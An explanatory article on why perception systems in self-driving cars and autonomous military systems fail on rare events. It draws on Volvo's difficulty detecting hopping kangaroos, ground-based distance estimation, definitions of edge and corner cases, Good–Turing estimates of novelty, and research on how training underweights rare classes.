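# Why machine perception fails on rare events in self-driving cars and autonomous military systems

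## How machine perception works, and why a kangaroo confused it

Machine perception is the use of sensors and software to work out what is nearby and where it is. Cars that brake for pedestrians, driverless taxis, drones that pick out targets and air-defence radar computers all depend on it. A perception system turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings, and other software (or a person) decides what to do about it. The data come from cameras, radar (which times reflected radio waves) or lidar (which times reflected laser light). Most of these systems now learn from examples. Engineers collect many labelled images and adjust the software until its output matches the labels. This works well for things that appear often in the examples and worst for things that appear rarely or never, which keep turning up on roads and battlefields.

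In the 2010s the Swedish carmaker Volvo developed Large Animal Detection, a function that spots a moose, elk or deer ahead, warns the driver and helps to brake. Martin Magnusson, a Volvo engineer, said before the launch that the first version concentrated on heavy animals such as moose and cows, and CarAdvice told Australian readers in *Volvo Animal Detection* not to expect it to help with kangaroos. In 2015 Volvo sent a team to a nature reserve near Canberra to film kangaroos, which Australian drivers hit more than 20,000 times a year by a motorists' association's count. About 18 months later the company still had no reliable way to detect them, according to the World Economic Forum's *Kangaroos are confusing self-driving cars*. David Pickett, Volvo Australia's technical manager, told the Australian Broadcasting Corporation in 2017 that a kangaroo in mid-air "actually looks like it's further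 away", and then looks closer when it lands.

The press reported this as a story about self-driving cars, with headlines such as CGTN's *Volvo's self-driving car "confused" by hopping kangaroos* and Mogg's *Volvo's driverless-car engineers face a kangaroo conundrum*. But Large Animal Detection was a driver-assistance feature on production cars, and Matthews (2017) placed it on that year's S90 and XC90 models. The cars in the Australian trial may have been different, since Just Auto's *saving skippy why volvos ad prototypes are confused by roos* describes them as autonomous XC90 prototypes. In its owner's manual, *Detecting obstructions with City Safety*, Volvo Cars calls the system a supplementary aid and leaves responsibility with the driver. So when the function misjudged a kangaroo, a person was still watching the road, which would not be true in a driverless car.

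### Reading distance off the ground

Several of the 2017 accounts gave the same explanation, that Volvo's software used the ground as its reference point. The underlying geometry is old and simple. Stein, Ferencz and Avni (2007), in *Estimating distance to an object using a sequence of images*, a patent application by the driver-assistance company Mobileye, set it out for a single camera looking ahead over a flat road. The horizon sits at a known height in the image. A point on the road far away appears just below the horizon, and a nearer point appears lower down. If the camera's height is known, the position of an object's feet gives its distance:

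distance = focal length × camera height / pixels between the horizon and the object's feet

The focal length, which engineers can express in pixels, describes how strongly the lens magnifies.

The following example illustrates the formula and is not meant to describe Volvo's code. A camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels is mounted 1.4 m above the road. The feet of an animal standing 30 m away appear about 47 pixels below the horizon, and the formula correctly returns 30 m. If the animal hops so that its feet are 0.5 m off the ground, they are only 0.9 m below the camera and appear 1,000 × 0.9 / 30 = 30 pixels below the horizon. The formula still uses the full 1.4 m, so it returns 1,000 × 1.4 / 30, or about 47 m, even though the animal is still 30 m away.

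The error grows quickly with the height of the hop. If *H* is the camera's height and *h* the height of the feet, the formula multiplies the true distance by *H* / (*H* − *h*). A half-metre hop increases every distance estimate by 56%, and a one-metre hop turns 30 m into 105 m. At 100 km/h, a car covers the missing 17 m of the first example in 0.6 seconds, a large loss of braking time. Landing also distorts the kangaroo's apparent speed. A body falls half a metre in about a third of a second, and over that time the estimate would drop from 47 m back to 30 m, so the kangaroo would appear to rush towards the car at about 50 metres per second.

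Engineers knew that small errors could throw the formula off. Stein and his co-inventors traced its errors mainly to misplacing the object's bottom edge or the horizon, and to roads that are not flat. With the numbers above, a one-degree dip of the car's nose that the software fails to correct would turn an estimate of 30 m into about 48 m, nearly the same mistake as the hop. They proposed measuring the object's width over many frames, then inferring distance from how wide it appears in each new one. This works for the back of a car, whose width does not change, but would work less well for a kangaroo, which, as Pickett pointed out, has a different outline when sitting, standing and moving.

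Radar complicates this explanation because it measures distance from the echo, so an animal's feet should make no difference to it. The Truth About Cars' *Defiant Kangaroos Stand Firmly in Path of Soulless, Self-Driving Future* (2017) reports both that Volvo's system measured distance by radar and that it used the ground as a reference. In Volvo's 2015 description, the radar scans for moving objects while the camera works out which way they are going. Perhaps the software would not brake until camera and radar agreed, but that is a guess. The geometry explains how a hop can produce the effect Pickett described, but it does not prove that this happened inside the car.

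### Missing examples, or a bad assumption?

The system may have failed because it was developed without kangaroos, or because it contained a rule that animals stand on the ground, which is false when an animal is hopping. The two explanations call for different repairs, and Pickett's remarks include elements of both.

Software's difficulty in recognising a kangaroo at all seems to come from having too few examples. Pickett told the Australian Broadcasting Corporation, in remarks relayed by CGTN, that the software first had to identify the kangaroo in its various shapes, much as it must identify tall people, short people and people in coats. More pictures should help, and researchers can get them. For instance, Australian developers lacked local data, so Lyu, Berrio and colleagues (2025) drew and labelled regions by hand in the 756 street images of *SydneyScapes*.

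More moose photographs or further tests in Sweden, however, would not have exposed the distance error, because the rule for judging distance holds for moose. Gilboy explained at the time, in *Volvo's Self-Driving Cars Can't Understand Kangaroos*, that a moose stays roughly level with the surface it walks on, so the Swedish tests did not reveal the weakness.

Hand-written rules and learning from data can lead to the same kind of failure. In *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, van Dijk and de Croon (2019) studied MonoDepth, a neural network that estimates distance from one image. It had learned from KITTI, a public collection of driving scenes, and nobody had programmed a ground rule into it. They cut cars out of some images and pasted them into others, as if at up to three times their original distance. When they changed both the car's size and its position in the image,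 the network estimated the distance correctly. When they changed only the position, the estimate was still usable, though slightly too long. When they changed only the size, the estimate did not change.

So the network had learned the ground rule from examples in which the rule was always true. It also had trouble with unfamiliar objects. When the researchers pasted a refrigerator and a dog into the road, the network registered them as flat road surface. Once the researchers painted a shadow underneath, it detected the dog and part of the refrigerator. Nearly every car in KITTI has a dark shadow under it, and the network had come to rely partly on a strong bottom edge to detect obstacles. This was one network with one training set, and van Dijk and de Croon cautioned that others might behave differently. Still, it shows that a system can learn an assumption from its examples that no programmer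 wrote into its code.

Going by the public evidence, a built-in assumption probably caused the distance error in the Volvo case, and the lack of kangaroos probably kept anyone from noticing it. One fix is a sensor that doesn't rely on the ground to judge distance. Lidar measures distance directly, and a pair of cameras can get it from the small shift between their two views. Neither way of measuring distance identifies the object, which Stein and his co-inventors named as lidar's weakness. Cost and supply also matter. Volvo put lidar on its EX90 and then dropped it for 2026, as Smy reported in *Volvo drops safety tech it said could reduce serious crashes*.

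### From sensor data to a decision

Distance is one entry in a longer chain of processing. The usual stages are detection, tracking, prediction and planning.

Detection finds objects in the current sensor data and typically gives each one a box, a label such as "pedestrian", and a confidence score for that label. (A related task, segmentation, labels every pixel.) Tracking links detections from one moment to the next, so the software can treat an animal in two successive frames as the same animal and calculate its speed and direction from its change in position. Prediction extends the track a few seconds ahead, often using the label, since a cyclist is likely to move differently from a parked van. Planning then chooses the vehicle's own path and speed.

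Each stage uses the output of the previous one. If detection places a kangaroo in mid-hop at 47 m instead of 30 m, tracking computes an absurd speed when it lands, prediction puts it in the wrong place, and planning may brake late or not at all, even though the planning software has no fault. Some newer designs combine several of these stages into one large network, which still performs the same tasks but makes it harder to find where an error began.

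A detector gets its abilities from training. Developers assemble a collection of images in which people have marked and named the objects. The software makes a guess about each image, and a formula scores how far the guess is from the human label. Training then changes the software's internal numbers, often many millions of them, in small steps that reduce the average of those scores:

average error = (error on example 1 + error on example 2 + … + error on example N) / N

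Training adjusts the model only to reduce its average error across all examples. It doesn't account for safety or whether an example matters, and a kind of object with a dozen examples among a million hardly affects the average.

Such collections can be very large and still have gaps. *Computer Vision based Animal Collision Avoidance Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes an animal detector trained on COCO, a standard collection of 328,000 images with over 2.5 million labelled objects in 91 classes. COCO's classes include zebras and giraffes but not kangaroos or moose.

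Most detectors use a closed-set classifier, a model that must give every input one of a fixed list of labels. The classifier computes a raw score for each label, then converts the raw scores into confidence scores that add up to 100%. It usually does this with a function called softmax, which raises *e* to the power of each raw score and divides each result by their sum. Suppose the labels are "cow", "cyclist" and "car", and a kangaroo gets raw scores of 2, 1 and 0. The confidence scores are then 67%, 24% and 9%, so the classifier outputs "cow".

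The 67% measures only how well "cow" scored against the other labels on the list, not whether the list contains the right answer. Raw scores of −8, −9 and −10 would mean a poor match with every label, yet they produce exactly the same percentages. Developers can check confidence scores against images that resemble the training data, and adjust them so that labels with 90% confidence are right about nine times in ten. But this check gives little evidence of how reliable the scores are for a kind of animal that was in neither set of images. Many detectors also have a "background" label for anything not of interest, and a kangaroo given that label is left out of the description of the road.

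### The systems in question, and the limits on their use

The machines that use these techniques vary widely in how much they do alone. Driver assistance, like Volvo's, warns or brakes while a person drives. A driverless taxi has what regulators call an automated driving system, which techAU's *Are Waymo's Autonomous Vehicles coming to Australia in 2026?* describes as hardware and software that can perform the whole task of driving on a sustained basis. Military ground vehicles face the same task, often without lanes, kerbs or a good map. Some drones carry target recognition software, which labels objects in military sensor data as kinds of target or non-target. Air-defence systems classify radar tracks as aircraft or missiles, and as friendly or hostile, sometimes with only seconds available.

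Engineers don't design any of these systems to work everywhere. A system's operating conditions are the roads, places, weather and speeds it is approved for (the technical term is "operational design domain"). These conditions can be narrowed as well as widened. Mulcrone's *'Like Victorian drivers'* (2026) relays a report, the only one so far, that California has barred the driverless-taxi company Waymo from its freeways. In Australia, fully driverless cars are not yet approved for any conditions because the law to approve them is still pending, according to techAU's *Australian sentiment drops Autonomous Vehicles as we wait for AV legislation* (2026).

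Volvo's manual contains an informal version of the same idea. It excludes large animals that are partly hidden, face the car head-on or tail-on, blend into the background, or are "running or moving quickly". A kangaroo crossing the road at speed was therefore outside the stated limits, as was a galloping moose. The car can still meet either one, because limits on operating conditions, which can keep a vehicle off a freeway or out of the snow, cannot keep animals off the road.

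A system needs a fallback for such moments, an action it takes when it cannot continue safely. Driver assistance returns control to the driver. A driverless taxi can stop, pull over or ask a remote operator, and a weapon can abort its attack or refer the decision to a person. The fallback often relies on the same perception system that is failing. In San Francisco in October 2023, another car threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which braked but ran over her and stopped. Its software did not detect that she was underneath. The taxi then pulled over, as it was programmed to do after a collision, and dragged her 20 feet, according to FreightWaves' *Why Robotaxis Keep Failing While AV Trucks Take the Slow Road*.

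## What counts as a rare event

The industry calls both the kangaroo near Canberra and the pedestrian under the Cruise taxi "edge cases", but they have little in common. The kangaroo was an unfamiliar kind of animal, while the pedestrian was one of the most familiar kinds of road user, but in an unusual place.

Published definitions don't agree either. BSI's *Edge case* (2022), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary for automated vehicles, defines an edge case as a single rare but plausible value in a scenario, while BSI's *Corner case* (2020) defines a corner case as a rare combination of values. Safety engineers Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation*, define an edge case as a rare situation that needs special design work. Under their definition, an icy road with low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian is only a corner case unless the combination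 affects the system in some new way. Perception researchers use "corner case" for almost any problem, from sensor faults to dangerous interactions, as the literature review in *ExceptionDrive* (2026) shows.

### Five ideas behind one term

These terms cover at least five separate ideas, and one event can fit several of them.

A rare class is a kind of object with few or no training examples, such as kangaroos in a European dataset. A rare scenario puts familiar objects in an unfamiliar arrangement. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* gives the example of a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross, and then drive on. If the person is a construction worker holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign round to "slow". Any decent training set contains people, poles and stop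 signs, but the right behaviour depends on how they are combined.

An out-of-distribution input comes from outside the conditions that produced the training data, which is not quite the same as being rare. If engineers film only on Swedish roads, a wild kangaroo is out of distribution, because they could film for decades without meeting one. White moose are rare but do live in Sweden, so the engineers might record one if they filmed for longer. To record a wild kangaroo, they would have to film somewhere else. In practice, researchers often call both animals out-of-distribution, because the training data contain neither.

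*Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (Jiang, Najibi and colleagues at Waymo, 2022) distinguishes rare examples from hard ones. A vehicle with an odd shape is rare, and more examples of it should reduce the errors. A vehicle almost hidden behind another, or so far away that only a few laser points land on it, is hard because the sensor data contain too little information, and it stays ambiguous even with ample training data. In their experiments, adding training examples on which an existing detector had made errors or had high uncertainty did not improve the retrained detector, but adding unusual examples did.

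A dangerous case is one where a mistake could injure someone, however often it comes up. Many robotaxi mishaps, such as Waymo's trouble with school buses, involve situations too common to count as edge cases, according to Tech Brew (2026). *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) explains that engineers who follow the safety standard ISO 21448, known as SOTIF, sort scenarios by whether they are known and, separately, by whether they are hazardous. They aim to shrink the group that is both unknown and hazardous.

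Koopman would define an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, whether or not people find it unusual. This is a useful correction, since companies sometimes call an incident an edge case to suggest that it hardly matters. But he also holds that, unless equipment is defective, any mistake an autonomous vehicle makes is by definition an edge case. That goes too far, because no evidence could then count against the claim that edge cases cause failures. It also implies that mistakes about nearly invisible objects come from missing examples, but more examples would not fix those mistakes if Jiang and colleagues are right.

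### Corner cases as gaps in the training data

*A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) tries to replace lists of examples with a single definition. It objects that the lists reflect what people find difficult. For example, one earlier paper counts a traffic jam as an anomaly, although BMW and Daimler have self-driving systems that work only in traffic jams.

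Their definition starts from the distribution of the training data, meaning which inputs occur in it, with which labels, and how often. Call a new sensor input *x*, its correct label *y*, and the distribution *P*. The input is a corner case if

*P*(*x*, *y*) ≈ 0

In other words, it falls in a low-density region, where the training data have almost no examples. Schmidt and colleagues then describe two main types:

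- In a semantic corner case, a new kind of thing appears in an otherwise ordinary scene. The label is almost absent from the training data, so *P*(*y*) ≈ 0, and the patch of the image showing the object looks unfamiliar, but the image as a whole looks normal.
- In a covariate corner case, known things appear under new conditions, such as fog, darkness or a failing sensor. The label is familiar, so *P*(*y*) > 0, but the whole input looks different, so *P*(*x*) ≈ 0.

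Schmidt and colleagues point out that a corner case stops being one when engineers add examples of it to the training data.

If we took the "≈ 0" in the formula literally, every new image would be a corner case, because no two camera images are identical. Someone therefore has to decide which images count as similar. Schmidt and colleagues used a neural network that condenses each image into a list of numbers. In one version of their method, an image counts as unusual if its list lies far from those of the training images.

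Researchers trained a method on Cityscapes, a collection of European street scenes without bad weather, and measured how well it told other images apart from Cityscapes images. On a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect, it scored 99.8% for images from Indian roads and 99.9% for a collection with fog, rain, snow and night scenes. Different cameras may have made both sets easier to distinguish. A fairer test used Cityscapes images with artificial fog added. A related method scored 68% in the lightest fog and 98.5% in the thickest. One network also labelled scenes less accurately as the fog thickened, scoring 75.8 out of 100 in the lightest fog and 68.5 in the thickest. Rarity is therefore a matter of degree, and whether fog counts as a corner case depends on how thick it is and where someone sets the threshold.

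### Five hard examples

In this framework, a kangaroo is a semantic corner case if the training data contain no kangaroos. Once engineers add a few thousand pictures of kangaroos standing and grazing, the label becomes familiar, but a kangaroo in mid-hop may still be rare. Jiang and colleagues studied this kind of rarity within the vehicle class. In Waymo's public data, about 96% of vehicles are between 3 and 7 metres long. A detector trained on all the labels scored 0.90 out of 1 on those, but only 0.60 on longer vehicles. Both groups have the label "vehicle", so counting examples per class would not reveal the problem.

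A cow in a city is a known object in an unusual place. According to Schmidt and colleagues, the cow behaves like an unknown object if the model relies on location to recognise things; otherwise, it is not a corner case at all. So the cow could be a problem for one system but not for another trained on the same images, and a definition based only on the data cannot capture that difference.

A cyclist carrying a ladder is harder to assign to either type. The detector may correctly output "cyclist" but draw the box too small, leaving two metres of ladder outside it. Schmidt and colleagues say that semantic corner cases include "unknown derivatives of known categories", which seems to fit. But their formula for the semantic type requires a label that is nearly absent from the training data, and "cyclist" is common. The covariate formula doesn't fit either, because the image as a whole looks normal.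 The general definition still covers this case, because the label "cyclist" almost never occurs with this appearance. The two types are therefore best read as the main kinds of corner case, not the only ones.

A person in an animal costume is a similar case. Jiang and colleagues mention pedestrians in Halloween costumes, and describe rare members of a known class as in-category but out-of-distribution. If the training data contain plenty of horses, an image of a person in a good horse costume may closely resemble those examples, so a check for unfamiliar inputs could pass it even though it belongs to a different class. From far enough away, the costume is also a difficult case, because a person might mistake it for a horse too.

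A deer in fog can combine several problems. If the training data contain neither deer nor fog, the case involves both a semantic shift (an unfamiliar object) and a covariate shift (unfamiliar conditions). If they contain many deer in sunshine and many foggy roads without deer, only the combination is missing. If the fog is thick enough to hide the deer, extra camera images won't help.

Schmidt and colleagues tested the effect of combining two kinds of novelty by adding artificial fog to Lost and Found, a set of street images with unexpected obstacles on the road. They ran two networks designed to flag unknown objects, each set to catch 95% of the obstacle pixels. One wrongly flagged 26% of the other pixels without fog and 41 to 45% with it. The second wrongly flagged between 15 and 18%, with or without fog.

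### Rare in which data, and where?

Whether an event is rare depends on place. A developer could reasonably call a cow in traffic an edge case in Stuttgart but not in Hyderabad. *IDD* (2018), which introduced a collection of driving images from India, includes a photograph of a herd of buffaloes on the road at dusk. *IDD-3D* (2022), which introduced a later collection with lidar, lists animals, hand carts and auto-rickshaws among the things that set Indian roads apart from those in European collections. A model trained on Cityscapes did worse on the Indian images and often mistook flat ground beside the road for the road itself.

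Ordinary things can be rare in the data too. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) notes that a dog crossing the road is a novelty to a model trained on Cityscapes, because the dataset has no class for dogs. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones. Season can also matter, as in Koopman's example of heavy parkas in summer.

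More worryingly, "child" and "stroller" are rare classes in nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset from Boston and Singapore. *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection* (2022) retrained detectors on all the classes without special measures for the rare ones, and they scored about 0.1 out of 100 on each of the two. The low score for children doesn't show up in the standard nuScenes benchmark, which merges children and adults into one "pedestrian" class whose score depends mostly on adults.

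The choice of classes also affects how uneven a dataset looks. *nuScenes* (2019) reports that the most common class in its dataset has about 10,000 times as many labels as the least common, compared with 36 times in KITTI. The paper attributes the imbalance to its finer classes, 23 in all, so the comparison does not show that the roads KITTI recorded were more uniform.

More examples seem to help. *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Fusion* (2023) reports that one detector scored 3.5 out of 100 on the rare classes of nuScenes and 30.2 on those of another dataset, Argoverse 2, probably because Argoverse 2 has more examples of each rare class. But the two datasets have different rare classes, so the number of examples may not explain the whole gap.

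Any figure for how much of driving is "long tail" therefore depends on the criteria used. Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, include night driving in their long-tail collection, although 11.6% of the nuScenes images show night scenes. For *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Waymo used automatic rules and AI models to search 6,391,012 miles of driving logs and selected 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. Human reviewers kept about 30% of those miles, or 0.03% of the total. One category covers rare objects "such as animals or furniture", but others cover cyclists, pedestrians and complicated intersections, so the 0.03% mixes rare classes with rare and dangerous scenarios. The search also relied on labels produced by software, so it could have missed objects that the software failed to detect.

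### How often will something new turn up?

The long tail is the very many kinds of situation that are each rare but together make up a real share of what a system meets. No one can list the kinds that a fleet of cars has not met yet, but it is possible to estimate how often they will turn up. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good worked on this problem at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, as *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) recounts. The Good–Turing estimate, in the form that *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) gives, is

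chance that the next encounter is of a new kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / number of encounters so far

Suppose a fleet has logged 10,000 encounters with objects on the road and sorted them into kinds, and 40 of the kinds appear exactly once. The estimated chance that the next encounter will be of a kind not in the log is 40 / 10,000, or 0.4%. If the fleet has 4,000 encounters next week, about 16 will be of kinds not in the log.

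This works because the next real encounter is in almost the same position as one removed at random from the log of 10,000. The removed encounter's kind will be missing from the other 9,999 only if it was the sole encounter of that kind, which is true of 40 of the 10,000. The next encounter therefore has almost the same chance of being new.

Some of next week's 16 may be repeats of each other. To estimate the number of distinct new kinds, statisticians use an extension called the Good–Toulmin estimator. If *t* is the number of new encounters divided by the number already logged, and *N*₁, *N*₂ and *N*₃ are the numbers of kinds seen once, twice and three times, then

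new kinds ≈ *t* *N*₁ − *t*² *N*₂ + *t*³ *N*₃ − …

Here *t* is 0.4. If 15 kinds had appeared twice and 8 had appeared three times, the first three terms would give 16 − 2.4 + 0.5, or about 14 new kinds.

These estimates assume that encounters are independent draws from a single, unchanging distribution, as *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) sets out. Real traffic violates these assumptions. Koopman, Kane and Black point out that strange-looking pedestrians arrive together at Halloween, and that a blizzard affects every car in a city on the same day. A fleet that moves from Phoenix to Perth is sampling a new distribution, so its old log is of little use for predicting what it will meet there.

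The 0.4% estimate also depends on what people choose to count as a kind. If every animal is an "animal", few kinds will be seen only once and the estimate will be close to zero. It will be higher if "grey kangaroo at dusk, facing left" is a separate kind, because many such kinds will be seen only once. The sorting must be accurate too, because if the software logs the first kangaroo as a cow, the count will miss a new kind.

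The weekly figure also depends on chance. Another 10,000 encounters from the same roads could have produced 30 or 50 kinds seen once, which would change the figure to 12 or 20. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) explains that no method can reliably estimate the probability behind this figure for every possible distribution. Some assumption about the shape of the tail is therefore unavoidable.

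How quickly the estimate falls over time roughly indicates how long the tail is. If there are only a few hundred kinds, those seen once will soon be seen again, and the estimate will fall towards zero. If there are millions, new kinds keep replacing those seen once, and the estimate falls slowly.

### Many surprises, or very costly ones?

This arithmetic doesn't include harm. A fleet can meet a long tail of different kinds of event even if no single event does much damage. The 16 new encounters a week might be unusual pieces of litter that the cars drive around without trouble. Even if each one made a car stop needlessly at a cost of $100, the weekly total would average $1,600 and rarely exceed $2,800.

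Harm is heavy-tailed when a few extreme events make up a large part of the total, so a long record without one gives a misleading average. Koopman's example is the Powerball lottery. A ticket has only a few possible outcomes, but the odds of the grand prize are 1 in 292,201,338, so someone who studied a million tickets would probably never see it. Payouts can therefore be extreme without a long tail of different kinds of outcome. He compares a severe crash to a lottery win in reverse, and such a crash may involve something as ordinary as a pedestrian at night.

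The average harm per encounter is the sum, over all kinds of encounter, of how often each kind occurs multiplied by the average harm when it does. A long tail describes only the frequencies, so concluding that harm is also heavy-tailed requires evidence about how severe the outcomes are. There is some reason to expect a link between rarity and harm, since a system is more likely to misjudge an object it has few examples of, but the consequences are very different depending on whether that object is a mattress or a child.

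The term "heavy-tailed" makes it easy to confuse how rare an event is with how much harm it does. In *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, an essay from Mobileye, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) call driving data "heavy-tailed" because many scenarios each appear only a handful of times. Koopman (2018) uses "heavy tail" in much the same way when he discusses the limits of road testing. Both describe how often different kinds of event occur, and neither usage implies anything about harm.

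## Why learning from examples fails on what is rare

Perception systems do worst on rare things because training gives rare examples very little weight, and random effects from common examples can outweigh what the model learns from rare ones. A model may also learn an object's usual surroundings instead of the object. Collecting more data reduces all three problems, but slowly.

### Rare classes barely change the average error

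For a classifier, the error on one example, which training averages with all the others, is usually

error = −ln(confidence in the correct label)

A confidence of 100% in the correct label gives an error of 0, and a confidence of 0.1% gives an error of 6.9. Suppose a million training images include ten of kangaroos, and the model gives "kangaroo" only 0.1% confidence on each of the ten. The model can get all ten wrong and still label 99.999% of the images correctly. The ten images add 10 × 6.9 / 1,000,000, or about 0.00007, to the average error. Raising the model's confidence in the correct label on all the other images from 99% to 99.01% would lower the average by about 0.0001, which is more than recognising every kangaroo would lower it.

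A large network can often fit the rare examples too if it trains long enough. But each training step makes the change that reduces average error fastest, so the network tends to learn the rare examples last. Glassner, Gispan and colleagues at General Motors in Israel described the same problem in *Closing the gap towards end-to-end autonomous vehicle system* (2019). Recordings of an expert driving on a highway mostly show the car going straight, so a network that minimises average error can do badly on curves and overtaking. The team proposed minimising the average error over only the examples with the largest errors, which gives up some performance on ordinary driving.

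A detector can perform much worse on rare classes than on common ones. *Towards Scalable Open-World 3D Perception* (Peri, 2026), a doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, groups 18 classes in the nuScenes driving dataset by their number of labelled examples. The scores below are average precision out of 100, a measure that rises when a detector finds more objects and falls when it raises false alarms. They come from experiments, first published in 2022, with a lidar detector called CenterPoint.

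| Version of the detector | Over 50,000 examples | 5,000 to 50,000 | Under 5,000 | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained on all 18 classes | 76.4 | 43.1 | 3.5 | 39.2 |
| Also trained on broader labels, such as "pedestrian" for a child | 77.1 | 45.1 | 4.3 | 40.4 |
| Broader labels, plus a check against a camera detector | 77.1 | 49.0 | 9.4 | 43.6 |

Rarity only partly explains these scores. Some rare objects, such as strollers, are also small, and Peri notes that lidar data can be too sparse even for a person to recognise them. The camera check, which discards lidar detections that have no camera detection nearby, raised the score on the rarest classes from 4.3 to 9.4 without any extra training examples of them. Some of the remaining errors are confusions between similar classes. With the camera check, the score for "child" rose from 5.3 to 15.2 when adults mistaken for children,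 and similar mix-ups, no longer counted as false alarms.

### Noise from common examples

Rarity also makes the learning signal unreliable, as Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, set out. For each example, training calculates a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to the model's internal numbers that would improve its result on that example. Nobody can calculate the average gradient over every situation a car might meet, so training estimates it from a random sample. If *X*₁ to *X*ₙ are the gradients of *n* examples, the estimate is

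*μ*₁ = (*X*₁ + *X*₂ + … + *X*ₙ) / *n*

This estimate is right on average, but it varies between samples. Its variance is *σ*² / *n*, where *σ*² is the variance of a single gradient.

Liu and Feng then divide situations into normal and critical ones. They assume that the gradients from normal situations cancel out on average, so that only critical situations have anything to teach about safety. A second estimate, *μ*₂, sets the normal gradients to zero before averaging. It has the same expected value as *μ*₁ but less noise. If gradients are typically about as large in critical situations as in normal ones, then

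variance of *μ*₁ ≥ variance of *μ*₂ / *ρ*

where *ρ* is the share of situations that are critical. If that share is one in a million, the ordinary estimate has at least a million times the variance of the other.

Most training batches also contain no critical situations. If one situation in a million is critical, a random sample of a million has about a 37% chance of containing none ((1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.37). Training usually uses much smaller batches, and with 1,000 examples in each, about 999 out of every 1,000 batches would contain no critical example.

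A simple case shows how much the noise from normal examples slows learning. Suppose one example in a million is critical, and each critical example moves one of the model's internal numbers one unit in the right direction, while each normal example moves it one unit in a random direction. After *n* examples, the useful changes add up to *n* / 1,000,000, and the random ones add up to a drift of about √*n*. The useful changes match the drift only after a trillion examples, a million of which are critical, whereas without the normal examples a single critical one would be enough to move the number in the right direction.

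This overstates the problem in some respects. Liu and Feng expect normal and rare examples to produce equally large gradients mainly at the start of training, when the network's weights are still random. Once a model gets the normal examples right, their gradients usually shrink, and those from rare examples stand out more. Normal examples also help a detector learn rare ones, because a detector that has learned from cows what legs and fur look like has less to learn about kangaroos.

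Ignoring the normal examples doesn't add any critical ones. Someone still has to find those, and Liu and Feng point out that a system needs to learn from near misses as well as crashes. They add that most research deals with imbalances of around a hundred to one, while the imbalance on the road may be a million to one.

### Learning the surroundings instead of the object

Any cue that predicts the label will reduce the average error, and an object's surroundings often predict it well. Suppose an elephant is 50 times as likely as a chair to produce a certain blurry shape in an image of a living room. If the training images show chairs in living rooms 10,000 times as often as elephants, "chair" is still the better answer by 200 to 1. That reasoning works in almost every living room, but it fails when the shape is an elephant.

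Three experiments from 2018 showed how heavily image recognition then depended on familiar conditions. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) used wildlife photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the American Southwest. These cameras stay in one place, so a network can learn the background along with the animals. The researchers trained a classifier on photographs from ten sites, then tested it on photographs from other days at those sites and from nine new sites in the same region, with the same kinds of animal. It misclassified 19% of images from the familiar sites and 41% from the new ones. The researchers estimated that reaching the same error rate at the new sites took about 20 times as many training examples of a species, roughly 10,000 instead of 500.

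The background was only part of the cause. When Beery and colleagues cropped the images to show just the animal, the error fell to 8% at familiar sites and 20% at new ones, still more than double. Lighting, camera type and viewing angle could also differ between sites. Training on four times as many cropped images from the same ten sites raised accuracy at new sites only from 80.6% to 83.4%. Locating the animals was less of a problem than identifying them. A detector scored about 77 out of 100 at familiar sites and 71 at new ones.

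In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) cut an elephant out of one photograph and pasted it at various positions into a picture of a living room. The detector had been trained on the COCO dataset, which includes elephants, but it often missed this one and in one position labelled it a chair. With the elephant added, it also stopped detecting a cup and a book, and it relabelled a chair as a couch. The researchers also moved pasted objects across 29 images in small steps. At about 21% of positions, the detections of the other objects no longer matched the originals, even by a loose standard. The figure was 4.5% when they counted only positions where the pasted object did not cover any other object.

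These errors could come from the odd combination of objects or from the pasting itself, which leaves sharp edges that ordinary photographs don't have. Rosenfeld and colleagues saw similar errors even when they copied an object to another place in its own picture. But one of their tests does show that nearby pixels affect the result. A detector labelled a partly visible cat "zebra", then labelled it "cat" when they blanked out everything else.

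In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) rendered 3D models of 30 objects found in traffic, such as school buses and fire trucks, against a plain background. From ordinary viewpoints, the Inception-v3 network labelled 83% of the images correctly. When the objects were randomly rotated and positioned, it labelled the median object correctly in only 3% of images. Correct labels were more common close to the camera, so some objects were probably too small in the image. But turning an object by about ten degrees could also make a correct label wrong. Adding difficult poses to the training data did little to help the network with other objects of the same classes. A network can therefore misidentify an overturned bus even when buses are common in its training data.

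### Do newer models have the same weaknesses?

At least one later model largely overcame the difficulty with odd poses. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) had people and several kinds of model choose between two labels for each image of an upright or rotated object. On the rotated objects, people were right 98.9% of the time and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash 97.7%. The best network trained only for vision scored 70.1%, where guessing would give 50%. Gemini is a vision-language model, trained on very large collections of images and text to describe and reason about scenes. Other vision-language models, versions of GPT-4 and Claude, did much worse on rotated objects than on upright ones.

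The researchers chose nearly half of the rotated images after another network had failed on them, which made the tested networks look somewhat worse. On the other half, the best vision-only network scored 82%. These scores are not comparable with Alcorn's, because choosing between two labels is easier than choosing among the 1,000 that Inception-v3 had.

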